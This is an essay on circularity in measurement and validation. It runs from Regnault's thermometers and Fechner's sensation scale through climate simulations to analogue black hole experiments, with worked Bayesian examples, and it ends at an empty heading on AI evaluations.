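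De Luc's reasoning relies on the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree. John Dalton, who thought that water's capacity for heat changed when hot and cold water mixed, argued that the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures. René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, argued that they were lower. Settling this would have required comparing the heat needed to warm water by one degree near freezing and near boiling, which requires a thermometer already known to have equal degrees.

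### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault devised a test for thermometers that didn't depend on a theory of heat. He built thermometers of the same type in different ways and checked whether their readings agreed, a property he called comparability. The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong.

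Regnault filled thermometers made of different kinds of glass with mercury. The slides give his results, with an air thermometer for comparison:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
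| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340 degrees they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. This is partly because glass expands too. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, so the kind of glass affects the reading. Air expands more than a hundred times as much as glass, so the kind of glass matters much less.

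The comparability test can eliminate a type of thermometer if its instruments give conflicting readings, since they cannot all be right. A type that passes may still be wrong, because its instruments can share an error. Suppose somebody relabelled every air thermometer, replacing each reading *t* with *t*²/100. Ice would still read 0 and boiling water 100, but 50 would become 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before would still agree, so comparability cannot show which scale has equal degrees.

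The comparability test may also be inconclusive. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a gaseous sulphur compound read nearly 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees. If thermometers filled with that gas had agreed among themselves as well as the air thermometers did, the test would have given no reason to prefer either gas. Granados Mateo (2026) adds in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that one can always think of something else to vary, so at some point Regnault had to judge that the air thermometers agreed well enough.

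Regnault's test has a great advantage over De Luc's because it assumes so little. If De Luc's mixtures had given strange results, he could have blamed either the mercury or his assumptions about heat, whereas Regnault had little besides the thermometers to blame when his mercury thermometers disagreed.

Regnault used mercury thermometers to find the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometers, although he had just shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable. Chang defends this choice. The tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, and mercury thermometers disagreed very little at the low temperatures in the tubes. Regnault also did not have to justify every step behind his final readings, because he was testing whether those readings agreed.

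### How a later standard corrects an earlier one

Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for using an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first. The first standard for temperature was the human body. People noticed that air and liquids expanded when things felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, instruments that show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers.

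The only reason to trust a thermoscope was that it mostly agreed with people's sensations, yet it could show that their sensations were wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, also mentions that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, contrary to what people feel.

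The thermoscope can overrule people's sensations, even though they are the only evidence in its favour, because it needed them to be right only in most cases, such as when boiling water felt hotter than snow. The two hands' sensations also contradict each other, so they can't both be right about the same water. Chang's principle of respect requires a later standard to agree with the earlier one as far as is plausible, but not in every case. He compares this to looking at his own scratched glasses, which he has to wear to see the scratches.

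To add numbers, makers next needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. The NYU slides list many proposals, including melting butter, the first night frost and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water was more promising, but its temperature also varied. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Both men used thermometers whose own scales depended on the boiling point. The temperature of steam varied less than that of the water, so Henry Cavendish recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam when marking the upper point.

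A starting assumption can be wrong without spoiling the result. Chang illustrates this with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced in measuring the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, which was that the mixing vessel also warmed or cooled them. The vessel would not affect the result if it started at the temperature of the mixture, but that was what Fahrenheit was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

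Suppose the fluids start at 20 and 80 degrees and would settle at 60 on their own, and warming the vessel by one degree takes a tenth as much heat as warming the mixture by one degree. The measured temperature is then (10 × 60 + *v*)/11, where *v* is the vessel's starting temperature. Starting the vessel at 50 gives 59.1. Starting it at 59.1 gives 59.92, and the next trial gives 59.99. Each round divides the error by 11, so a poor first guess hardly matters. But the procedure removes only the error due to the vessel. If the thermometer's degrees are unequal, the results will converge on its mistaken reading.

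Investigators also used this approach to extend the scale. To find the freezing point of mercury, Cavendish had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. Granados Mateo reports that the methods converged on about −40°C, although no one had proved any of them reliable at such temperatures.

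William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He based his first version on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and revised it after James Joule's work on the conversion of heat into work. In the revised version, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at the hotter one to the heat it gives out at the colder one:

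T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300 would be working between temperatures in the ratio 4 to 3, such as 400 and 300 kelvin. Once physicists accept this definition, they can no longer relabel the scale by squaring its readings, because that would change the ratios.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so physicists had to connect the definition with real thermometers. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow Thomson's scale exactly. To estimate how far real gases are from ideal, Joule and Thomson measured how their temperature changes as they expand. They had to use ordinary thermometers for these measurements. According to the NYU slides, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier put the scale into practice by repeated correction. Physicists first assume the gas thermometer is right, use its readings to estimate how far the gas departs from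 ideal behaviour, and then correct the readings. The new scale thus corrects the air thermometer, as the thermoscope corrected people's sensations.

### Coherent but wrong

This could in principle produce instruments and theories that agree with one another and are wrong. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of kilns too hot for mercury thermometers by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Other methods later replaced his. According to Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was "in their agreement with each other". Their agreement would not have revealed an error they all shared.

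Chang accepts that agreement does not guarantee truth. As a coherentist, he thinks beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, not by resting on a foundation that needs no support. He argues that even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, scientists can't use it to judge their progress, because they can't compare a thermometer's readings with the true temperatures. They can, however, judge whether a new standard is more precise, more consistent or more widely applicable than the old one.

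The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes a similar view. In a passage that Isaac quotes, he writes that before anyone has built a thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question" of which liquid expands evenly. To compare the readings directly with nature, one would need a "god-like view" of nature, theory and measurement separately. Tal explains that on this account, the circle looks vicious only to someone who demands a starting point without presuppositions. Physicists can now use current theory to explain why the early choices worked, and the people who made them had reasons at the time.

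Isaac thinks coherentists concede too much. He agrees that measurement develops in loops, but argues that we can still use the outcome to learn something about the world that does not depend on human interests or a particular theory. He bases this argument on two features of successful measurement, convergence and precision.

Measurements converge when methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, using Einstein's theory of that motion. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron with drops of oil, using a theory of how spheres move through a viscous fluid, and divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by the result. He treated Brownian motion only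 as a source of noise. Their agreement could be an illusion only if errors in the two theories distorted the number by the same amount. Both methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as evidence for that. He claims only that the number is a stable feature of the world.

Isaac uses "precision" to mean that repeated measurements give nearly the same value. Biologists who find an animal that doesn't fit their categories can redraw the categories, but someone who measures 100.0 one day and 101.2 the next can't redefine the difference between the two numbers. An investigator can reduce that difference only by finding conditions in which nature is stable. By 1911 Millikan was measuring Avogadro's number to four significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had more than nine.

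World time, which Isaac discusses, is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and the clocks that agreed best with earlier averages get the most weight. This weighting can't make unstable clocks stable. If some clocks had agreed last month only by luck, they would probably drift apart next month. Continued agreement would therefore be evidence against the objection that scientists produce agreement by ignoring the instruments that disagree.

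Isaac derives what he calls fixed-point realism from convergence and precision. He holds that successful measurements reveal stable points, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them, and that both will survive even a complete change in the theory of heat. The argument seems stronger for the points than for the distances. If we relabel a thermometer by squaring its readings, water still boils at a stable point, but the temperature that used to read 50 is no longer halfway between those that read 0 and 100. No amount of precision can rule out this relabelling. The distances are supported by the agreement of methods based on different principles, which Regnault did not show by comparing air thermometers with one another.

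### Fechner's measure of sensation

In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner proposed a way to measure how strong a sensation is. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, argues that Fechner faced the same circularity as the makers of thermometers. He could measure a stimulus, such as a weight in someone's hand. To infer the strength of the sensation from the stimulus, he had to know how the two were related, but he had no independent measure of sensation with which to establish that relation.

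Fechner began with a regularity that Ernst Heinrich Weber had found. The smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔR / R = c

R is the stimulus, ΔR is the smallest noticeable change, and *c* is a constant for each sense. If *c* is 0.02 for weights, a person holding 100 grams notices an extra 2 grams, while one holding 200 grams needs an extra 4. Fechner took the just noticeable difference as his unit and assumed that every such difference adds the same amount of sensation. It takes about 35 steps of 2% to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Doubling the weight therefore always adds the same amount of sensation, which gives Fechner's law:

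E = z · log R

E is the strength of the sensation, *z* is a constant, and R is now the stimulus as a multiple of the weakest one a person can feel. The assumption that all just noticeable differences are equal has the same role as the assumption that mercury rises equally for every degree, and Fechner could not test it either.

Luchetti points to a less famous assumption, that all human beings share the same physiology. Fechner often experimented only on himself. He repeated his comparisons many times and used statistics to allow for variation in his judgements, but this could not show whether other people's senses worked like his. Regnault had tested the corresponding assumption about mercury thermometers by changing the glass, and found that the type of glass mattered. Luchetti defends Fechner's assumption as a temporary anchor, because too little was known about the nervous system to allow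 for individual differences, and Fechner could hardly have begun without it.

In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one weight was half as heavy as another, or one sound twice as loud. He concluded from their answers that just noticeable differences are not equal, and replaced Fechner's logarithm with a power law, in which sensation is proportional to the stimulus raised to some power. Luchetti regards Fechner's scale as a first iteration because it produced exact predictions that later psychologists could test and improve on. Chang and Barwich (2015) likewise argue in *Sensory Measurements* that sensory measurements face the same problems as physical ones, and that scientists address them in both cases by epistemic iteration.

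It is less clear here than in the thermoscope case that the later standard corrected the earlier one. Stevens relied on people to judge ratios accurately, and their accuracy is also hard to check. If his results conflict with Fechner's, at least one method is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. Luchetti notes that psychologists still debate whether the two laws are compatible.

Some critics doubted that there was anything to measure. Johannes von Kries, a contemporary of Fechner, thought it meaningless to call one pain exactly ten times as strong as another. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, distinguishes this objection from the complaint that a particular procedure is poor. A better procedure would resolve that complaint, but if pains have only an order, from weaker to stronger, no procedure could measure the distances between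 them.

Researchers routinely average scores for happiness and depression, but which group has the higher average can depend on the scale used. Suppose two people in one group have happiness scores of 1 and 9, and two in another group have scores of 4 and 5. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four people in the same order, but the averages become 2 and about 2.12, so the second group now has the higher average. If happiness has only an order, neither set of numbers is better, and the averages don't show which group is happier.

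Optimists reply that temperature also began as a mere ordering. The psychologist Joel Michell answers that not everything that comes in degrees has to turn out like temperature. Larroulet Philippi finds that no version of von Kries's objection gives optimists a good reason to give up, but thinks they must now make their case.

### Supporting a test and a theory together

Psychologists who want to measure an attribute such as anxiety usually have no physical stimulus to start from. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging psychological tests by construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. They held that an attribute gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of laws connecting it to other attributes and to observable things. Psychologists validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

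Suppose a theory implies that anxious people sleep badly, avoid speaking in public and have a fast pulse before exams. If people with high scores on a new questionnaire do all of these more than others, the result supports the questionnaire and the theory together. If their pulse is normal, either the questionnaire doesn't measure anxiety or the theory is wrong about pulses. Other anxiety questionnaires can help show which. If they all fail to predict a fast pulse too, the theory is more likely to be wrong, unless the questionnaires share a flaw, such as relying on people to admit that they are anxious.

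Regnault removed as many assumptions as he could, whereas a network adds assumptions and relies on the connections between them. How well a network tests a measure depends on how much its predictions rule out. Regnault could detect a disagreement of a fraction of a degree. The prediction that anxious people sleep worse than others is so loose that a questionnaire measuring general unhappiness might also satisfy it. Luchetti cites critics who think that theories of construct validity explain too little about how an attribute, the psychological phenomena and the test scores are related, and that people can therefore interpret the same scores in different ways.

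### What temperature had

Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath, and anyone could read them. A person answering a questionnaire is both what the psychologist is measuring and, as Luchetti emphasises, part of the measuring instrument. People interpret the same statement differently, and one person's interpretation may change over time. If a patient rates her quality of life as 7 before an illness and 7 a year after it, her life may be as good as before, or she may have changed her idea of what a 7 is. Psychologists cannot give two people the same quality of life and compare their answers, and they have no fixed point, like melting ice, for calibrating everyone's answers.

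People who disagreed about temperature could also accept a narrower definition without losing much. When water boiled at different temperatures in different vessels, they could specify the vessel or use the temperature of the steam instead. Tal doubts that researchers can stabilise measures of well-being and quality of life in this way, citing Anna Alexandrova and Leah McClimans. Alexandrova argues that what counts as well-being is partly an ethical question, whose answer depends on context. McClimans argues that uniform questions are not always desirable, because open-ended ones may be needed to learn what matters to a patient. If researchers dropped every question that patients understood differently, the scores might agree better but leave out what some patients care about most.

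Luchetti recommends judging a psychological measure by its purpose and stating which assumptions that purpose requires. A questionnaire might be good enough to show that most patients can do more of what they value after a hip operation, if the patients understand its questions the same way before and after. To claim that the operation improves their lives twice as much as a drug does, researchers would also have to show that equal differences in score represent equal improvements.

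## Simulating systems that cannot be observed

Climate scientists cannot observe the climate of 2100, and nobody has measured the radiation that black holes may give off. To study such things, researchers often build an imitation, which may be a computer program or a physical system in a laboratory. They then have to justify trusting it without observing what it imitates. A psychologist who doubts a questionnaire, by contrast, can at least talk to the patients who filled it in.

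### The regress in computer simulation

A computer simulation usually starts from equations for how a system changes. The program takes the state of the system at one moment, such as the temperature and wind at many points around the Earth, calculates the state a few minutes later, and repeats the process. Collins's regress seems to apply here too, because if nobody can observe the system, researchers may have only the simulation itself to check its results against. The philosopher Axel Gelfert has asked whether simulations are more prone to this regress than experiments.

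There is some reason to think that simulations are especially vulnerable to circularity. If gravitational waves were passing through Weber's laboratory, they acted on his aluminium bar whether or not he understood them. A program produces only what follows from its equations, its code and the machine that runs it, so if the equations leave something out, running it again will not reveal the omission. But researchers can switch off one process in a program, double a constant or use a different method of calculation, and see which results still hold. Gelfert concludes that checks of this kind, broadly understood, keep simulations from being especially vulnerable. He seems right about errors inside the program. The checks are less reassuring about the equations, since a result may hold under every change the researchers think of and still depend on something they all overlooked.

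One common check on the program is a benchmark problem, a case with a known exact solution. Someone simulating the motion of planets can try the program on two bodies. Like other known-answer tests, this one may not show how the program performs on the cases of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* points out that people often use simulations precisely because they have no exact solution for those cases. A program that handles two planets well may go wrong when three pass close together and the forces change sharply within a single time step.

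Researchers can also shorten the time step and see whether the results settle. If repeated halving gives 10.8, 10.4, 10.2 and 10.1, the exact solution of the equations is probably close to 10. But if the true value in nature is 12, the equations are wrong, and shorter steps only bring the results closer to 10.

### Solving the equations and choosing them

These checks belong to verification, not validation. Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that verification is a separate, mathematical matter, and that validation is the old question of whether a model represents its target. They conclude that simulation raises no new philosophical problem.

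The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that researchers cannot, in practice, test whether a simulation's equations are appropriate separately from whether the program solves them accurately. Climate simulations, for example, divide the atmosphere into boxes much larger than a single cloud, so programmers add a rule that links a box's average cloudiness to its average humidity. No basic law of physics has this form, and the best numbers to put in the rule may depend on the size of the box. Making the boxes smaller can therefore change which equations are appropriate as well as how accurately the program solves them.

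Modellers also choose equations partly to offset errors in the calculation. Winsberg gives an example from Johannes Lenhard. Early simulations of the atmosphere became unstable after a few simulated weeks. The meteorologist Akio Arakawa kept them stable by changing the calculation so that certain quantities, such as kinetic energy, could not grow artificially. Modellers accepted the change largely because it made the simulated atmosphere behave more like the real one.

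Frigg and Reiss could answer that we can still ask separately whether the equations are right and whether the program solves them. Winsberg accepts that this distinction is useful. But he argues that when a simulation built by such adjustments matches observations, the match is evidence for the combination of equations, approximations and code, and does not show that each part is sound. Two errors that offset each other in today's climate may not do so in a warmer one.

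### What a match with past data shows

The main method of validation is to compare a simulation's output with observations. For the climate, these come from the past, and modellers may already have used them to set uncertain numbers in the program, a practice called tuning. A very simple case shows how little a good fit can then establish. Suppose that

warming = s × (G − A)

where G is the heating effect of greenhouse gases, A is the cooling effect of pollution particles that reflect sunlight, and *s* is how strongly the temperature responds. Over the past century G was 3 and the temperature rose by 1 degree, but nobody knows *s* or A. In the future G will be 6 and A will stay the same.

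| | *s* | A | Past warming | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second version | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Both versions fit the past perfectly, yet their predictions differ by 1.5 degrees. Testing them on a period not used for tuning may not show which is right. If G and A were both half as large in that period, both versions would give half a degree of warming. A volcanic eruption would be a better test. If it reflected enough sunlight to add 1 to A, the first version would give half a degree of cooling and the second a whole degree.

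Wendy Parker complains that modellers often put simulated and observed data side by side without explaining what the match is supposed to show. She recommends asking whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false, an idea she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. The record of past warming is a poor test of whether *s* is 0.5, because a simulation with *s* = 1 reproduces it too, and the eruption is a better test.

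The same problem arises when a simulation is meant to explain a pattern rather than predict one. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of households on a chessboard and let unhappy households move. The board became segregated even when each household had only a mild preference for neighbours of its own group. This shows that mild preferences can produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city, because strong preferences lead to the same pattern.

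Researchers can learn more by testing parts of a simulation separately, for example by comparing its rule for clouds with measurements of real clouds. This gives them partial information about the target without revealing the climate of 2100, so it avoids the circularity in the way Steel requires. These tests don't show whether the parts will work together in the same way under conditions nobody has observed.

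### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists who study the radiation of black holes have never detected it, whereas climate scientists can at least observe today's atmosphere. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot escape, and its boundary is called the horizon. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should nevertheless give off faint radiation like that of a warm body. In the usual rough picture, quantum fluctuations near the horizon create pairs of particles, and sometimes one falls in while the other escapes.

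Larger black holes should be colder. According to *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018), the black holes that astronomers can detect would be several million times colder than the microwave radiation that fills the universe, so their own radiation is far too weak to pick out.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the prediction. If one traces the escaping radiation back to the horizon, its wavelength becomes shorter than the Planck length. Hawking's calculation relies on theories that physicists expect to fail at such tiny distances. They call this the trans-Planckian problem.

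The physicist William Unruh found a system with a similar problem that people can build. *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) recounts that in a 1972 seminar Unruh compared light falling into a black hole to a fish screaming inside a waterfall. Where the water falls faster than sound travels through it, the scream cannot get out. In 1981 Unruh showed that the equations for sound in such a flow can take the same form as Hawking's equations for black holes, and that the flow should give off a faint thermal sound. He called the system a dumb hole, meaning mute. Tracing this sound back to the horizon gives a wavelength shorter than the distance between atoms, a scale at which the equations for a continuous fluid fail. With a dumb hole, though, experimenters can test whether this failure prevents the radiation.

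In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported evidence of spontaneous Hawking radiation in a sonic analogue of a black hole. He used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum system, and made part of it flow faster than sound, which created a horizon for sound. He measured correlations between the two sides of the horizon, not the radiation itself, and inferred that pairs of sound particles were entangled, meaning that they shared a quantum state, as one would expect from Hawking's theory. Nobody could do this with a black hole, because an outside observer cannot see beyond the horizon. Earlier experiments with water waves had shown the effect only when experimenters stimulated it by sending waves in. Crowther and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced Steinhauer's result, but they accepted it for the sake of argument because their objection concerns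 what it could show about black holes.

### The argument in five steps

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments like Steinhauer's could confirm that black holes radiate. Their argument has five steps:

1. A theoretical framework describes the laboratory system well enough for the purpose.
2. Another framework describes the target well enough.
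3. The two frameworks have the same mathematical form.
4. Researchers want to know how the target behaves in conditions where they cannot observe it.
5. They can show by experiment that the laboratory system produces a certain effect.

Some researchers who simulate an unobservable system infer that it produces an effect corresponding to the one they observe in the simulator. They base this inference on the mathematics the two systems share and on universality arguments, which give reasons for thinking that the effect does not depend on what a system is made of. Some of these reasons come from calculations, and others would come from finding the effect in several different materials.

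Crowther and colleagues accept the first step, because physicists have tested the theory of cold gases thoroughly, but they object to the second. The framework for black holes treats matter as quantum fields in curved space and time, and with suitable assumptions about the smallest scales, it implies Hawking radiation. Anyone who grants that the framework describes real black holes has therefore already granted the radiation, and a cold gas will not reassure anyone who doubts the framework. The argument assumes what it is supposed to confirm, much as the fourth premise of the extrapolator's circle would lead us to expect.

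They compare this with a pendulum and an electrical circuit whose oscillations follow the same equation. A physicist can use one to learn about the other, but only because people have observed both and checked that the equation fits. The framework for black holes has had no comparable test. Its other main prediction concerns variations in density in the early universe. Observations fit this prediction, but the test also relies on inflation, a disputed theory of how the universe first expanded.

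Nappo and Cangiotti think the objection would rule out too much. In 1610 Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because the wavy lines on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had confirmed, but his observations were surely evidence. This is a good reply to the view that evidence can never depend on an unconfirmed assumption. But Galileo was observing the Moon itself and used the Earth to interpret what he saw, whereas Steinhauer had no observation of a black hole's radiation to interpret.

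### What a laboratory result can change

The second step would be easier to defend if it only had to be probable. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, therefore restate the argument in Bayesian terms, calculating how much new evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. They introduce a general assumption, U, that physics at the smallest scales makes no significant difference to the radiation. If U bears on both the laboratory system and black holes, evidence from one can affect the probability of the other.

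Suppose that U has a probability of 0.5. A laboratory system shows the effect with probability 0.9 if U is true and 0.3 if it is false. For a black hole, the corresponding figures are 0.9 and 0.2. Before any experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Then one experiment finds the effect. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of U rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

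and the probability that black holes radiate rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The experiment could also have counted against Hawking. If it had failed to find the effect, the probability of U would have fallen to 0.125 and that of the radiation to about 0.29.

Each further success in another material helps less than the last. The table shows the effect of these successes with the figures above, with a weaker connection between U and black holes, and with no connection. It assumes that the experiments are independent given whether U is true.

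| Successful experiments | Probability of U | Black holes radiate: 0.9 if U, 0.2 if not | 0.6 if U, 0.5 if not | 0.55 either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.875 | 0.596 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Experiments can at most make U certain, and even then black holes might fail to radiate for some other reason. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues call this limit saturation. The largest possible gain in the target's probability is the initial probability that U is false, multiplied by the difference U makes to the target's probability, which here is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35. In their own similar example, three or four successful experiments come close to the limit. This limit counts against the hope that such experiments might provide "conclusive" support, which Crowther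 and colleagues quote from Thébault's *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016). The version that Nappo and Cangiotti quote has "substantial" instead.

The last column shows that the shared mathematics alone does not make the laboratory result evidence about black holes. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues agree that without a common assumption like U, the laboratory result would not change the probability for black holes, even if the two sets of equations were identical.

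Crowther and colleagues reply that the calculation still presupposes the answer, though in a weaker form, because letting U affect the probability for black holes assumes that black holes may belong with the fluids. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make physicists ever surer of Hawking radiation "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare this to growing more confident that the population of China as a whole is conscious by observing thousands of conscious humans. Someone who denies that consciousness depends on how a system is organised would say that observing the humans is irrelevant.

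We can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose a sceptic assigns the connection in the third column a probability of only 10%. If the connection does not hold, the sceptic keeps the probability of the radiation at 0.55 whatever happens in the laboratory. One success then raises the sceptic's overall probability of the radiation to 0.1 × 0.725 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.57, and no number of successes can raise it above 0.585. The 10% never changes, because the gas would behave the same way whether or not U had anything to do with black holes.

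Both sides are therefore partly right. The experiments cannot show that the connection exists, so a sceptic who gives it no chance can ignore them without contradiction. Anyone who gives it some chance should become a little more confident, as Crowther and colleagues admit. The two sides still disagree about how probable the connection is, which depends on evidence from outside the laboratory.

### Reasons to think the connection holds

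Universality arguments might provide such evidence. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed that Hawking radiation hardly depends on physics at the smallest scales if certain conditions hold. For example, the shortest waves must start in their lowest energy state and then change gradually, and there must be a preferred frame of reference that falls freely towards the horizon. The same conditions are required for fluids and black holes, but finding the effect in a fluid does not show that a black hole meets them. Nappo and Cangiotti note that Unruh and Schützhold did not consider it unphysical for the conditions to fail. Crowther and colleagues add that a preferred frame conflicts with a basic principle of relativity, and that experiments have made violations of this principle unlikely except under strict conditions.

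Finding the effect in water, cold gas and pulses of light would show that it is common among very different materials. That would make U more credible as a general claim, but it would be little evidence of whether black holes are an exception. Nobody has a tested theory of gravity at the scale where the exception would arise.

Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, argue that researchers can gain experimental knowledge of a target they cannot access if they can support the inference from the model to the target with independent kinds of inductive reasoning. They call this inductive triangulation. They expect the next generation of analogue experiments to make theories about inaccessible phenomena "well supported".

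Inaccessibility does not seem decisive in itself. Nobody can put an instrument in the centre of the Sun, but physicists can study nuclear reactions in laboratories and compare what they learn with the neutrinos that reach the Earth from the Sun. Those neutrinos are evidence from the target, though, and black holes have so far provided no comparable evidence about their radiation, so triangulation for black holes has to rely much more on theory.

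Nappo and Cangiotti propose a more modest justification, based on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy from 1963. Hesse distinguished formal analogies, in which two systems share only a mathematical structure, from material ones, which can support predictions. A material analogy must meet three conditions:

- Scientists can recognise the similarities independently of the inference they want to draw.
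- The similarities are relevant, causally or as part of an explanation, to the predicted effect.
- Scientists know of no critical difference that would undermine the inference.

Nappo and Cangiotti argue that dumb holes meet all three. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable horizon, waves with a maximum speed, and small-scale physics that may affect those waves. Physicists can recognise these similarities without accepting Hawking's calculation, so the argument does not begin with the disputed second step. The similarities matter because Hawking's calculation does not specify in detail how the radiation is produced. If sound near a horizon produces the effect even though the fluid equations fail at short distances, light near a black hole might too.

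The third condition is the hardest to meet. Physicists know that the spacing of atoms in a fluid changes how the shortest waves travel, but nobody knows what happens to the shortest waves near a black hole. Unruh has written that something could make gravity behave differently, but that it is "hard to imagine what that something could be". This reasoning resembles simple induction, which lets people extrapolate more freely when they know less.

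Nappo and Cangiotti cite calculations in which several other mechanisms for the shortest waves also produce the radiation, so their case does not rest only on a failure to imagine alternatives. They also admit that the results become ambiguous when short waves in the fluid travel at nearly the same speed as long ones. They conclude that the experiments provide limited support, and that significant confirmation would require something like direct observation. This seems fair, although it still depends on experts' judgement about which similarities matter.

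The two favourable accounts recommend different experiments. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues argue that an effect in a poorly understood material, such as superfluid helium-3, would be more informative because physicists are less sure that their theory of it is right. Nappo and Cangiotti object that experimenters need to understand a material well to recognise the effect in it, and they would prefer experiments under conditions more like those of a black hole. In the example, if an unfamiliar material gave a misleading positive result with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3 when U was false, one success would raise the probability for black holes only from 0.55 to 0.62.

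Physicists have used the Fermi space telescope to search for very small black holes left over from the early universe, which would be much hotter than the ones astronomers have found. If they detected the predicted radiation from one, they would no longer need fluids to learn whether black holes radiate. But Crowther and colleagues accept that physicists could then use fluids as ordinary experiments to investigate other questions about black holes.

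### When agreement among models is evidence

How much agreement among several models should increase trust in a result depends on how likely they would be to agree if the result were wrong. Suppose three climate simulations predict that a region will become drier, and researchers initially thought there was a 50% chance of this. Each simulation has a 90% chance of predicting drying if the region will become drier, and a 30% chance if it won't.

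If the three simulations err independently, their agreement is 27 times as likely when the prediction is true as when it is false (3 × 3 × 3), so the prediction's probability rises from 50% to 96%. If they all use the same rule for clouds, and that rule alone determines whether they predict drying, their agreement is no more informative than a single simulation's result, and the probability rises only to 75%. If the rule would make them predict drying whether or not it occurs, the probability stays at 50%. The simulations agree in all three cases, so researchers have to examine how they were built to know how strongly the agreement supports the prediction.

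Even independent models may share a limited connection to the target. Experiments with water, cold gas and light might test U in different ways, but they bear on black holes only through U, so their combined support levels off at 0.9 in the example. Perrin and Millikan did not have this problem because they both measured Avogadro's number itself.

Without the shared assumption U, the laboratory results would have no bearing on black holes, whereas the shared rule for clouds makes agreement among the simulations less valuable. The difference is that the experiments can provide evidence against U, because the atoms in Steinhauer's gas could have prevented the effect. A program that correctly solved Unruh's equations for a continuous fluid would produce the radiation every time, because the equations imply it and leave out the atoms. Likewise, ten programs that correctly solved Hawking's equations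 would all show black holes radiating, even if real black holes did not.

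## Whether AI evaluations measure what they are named for

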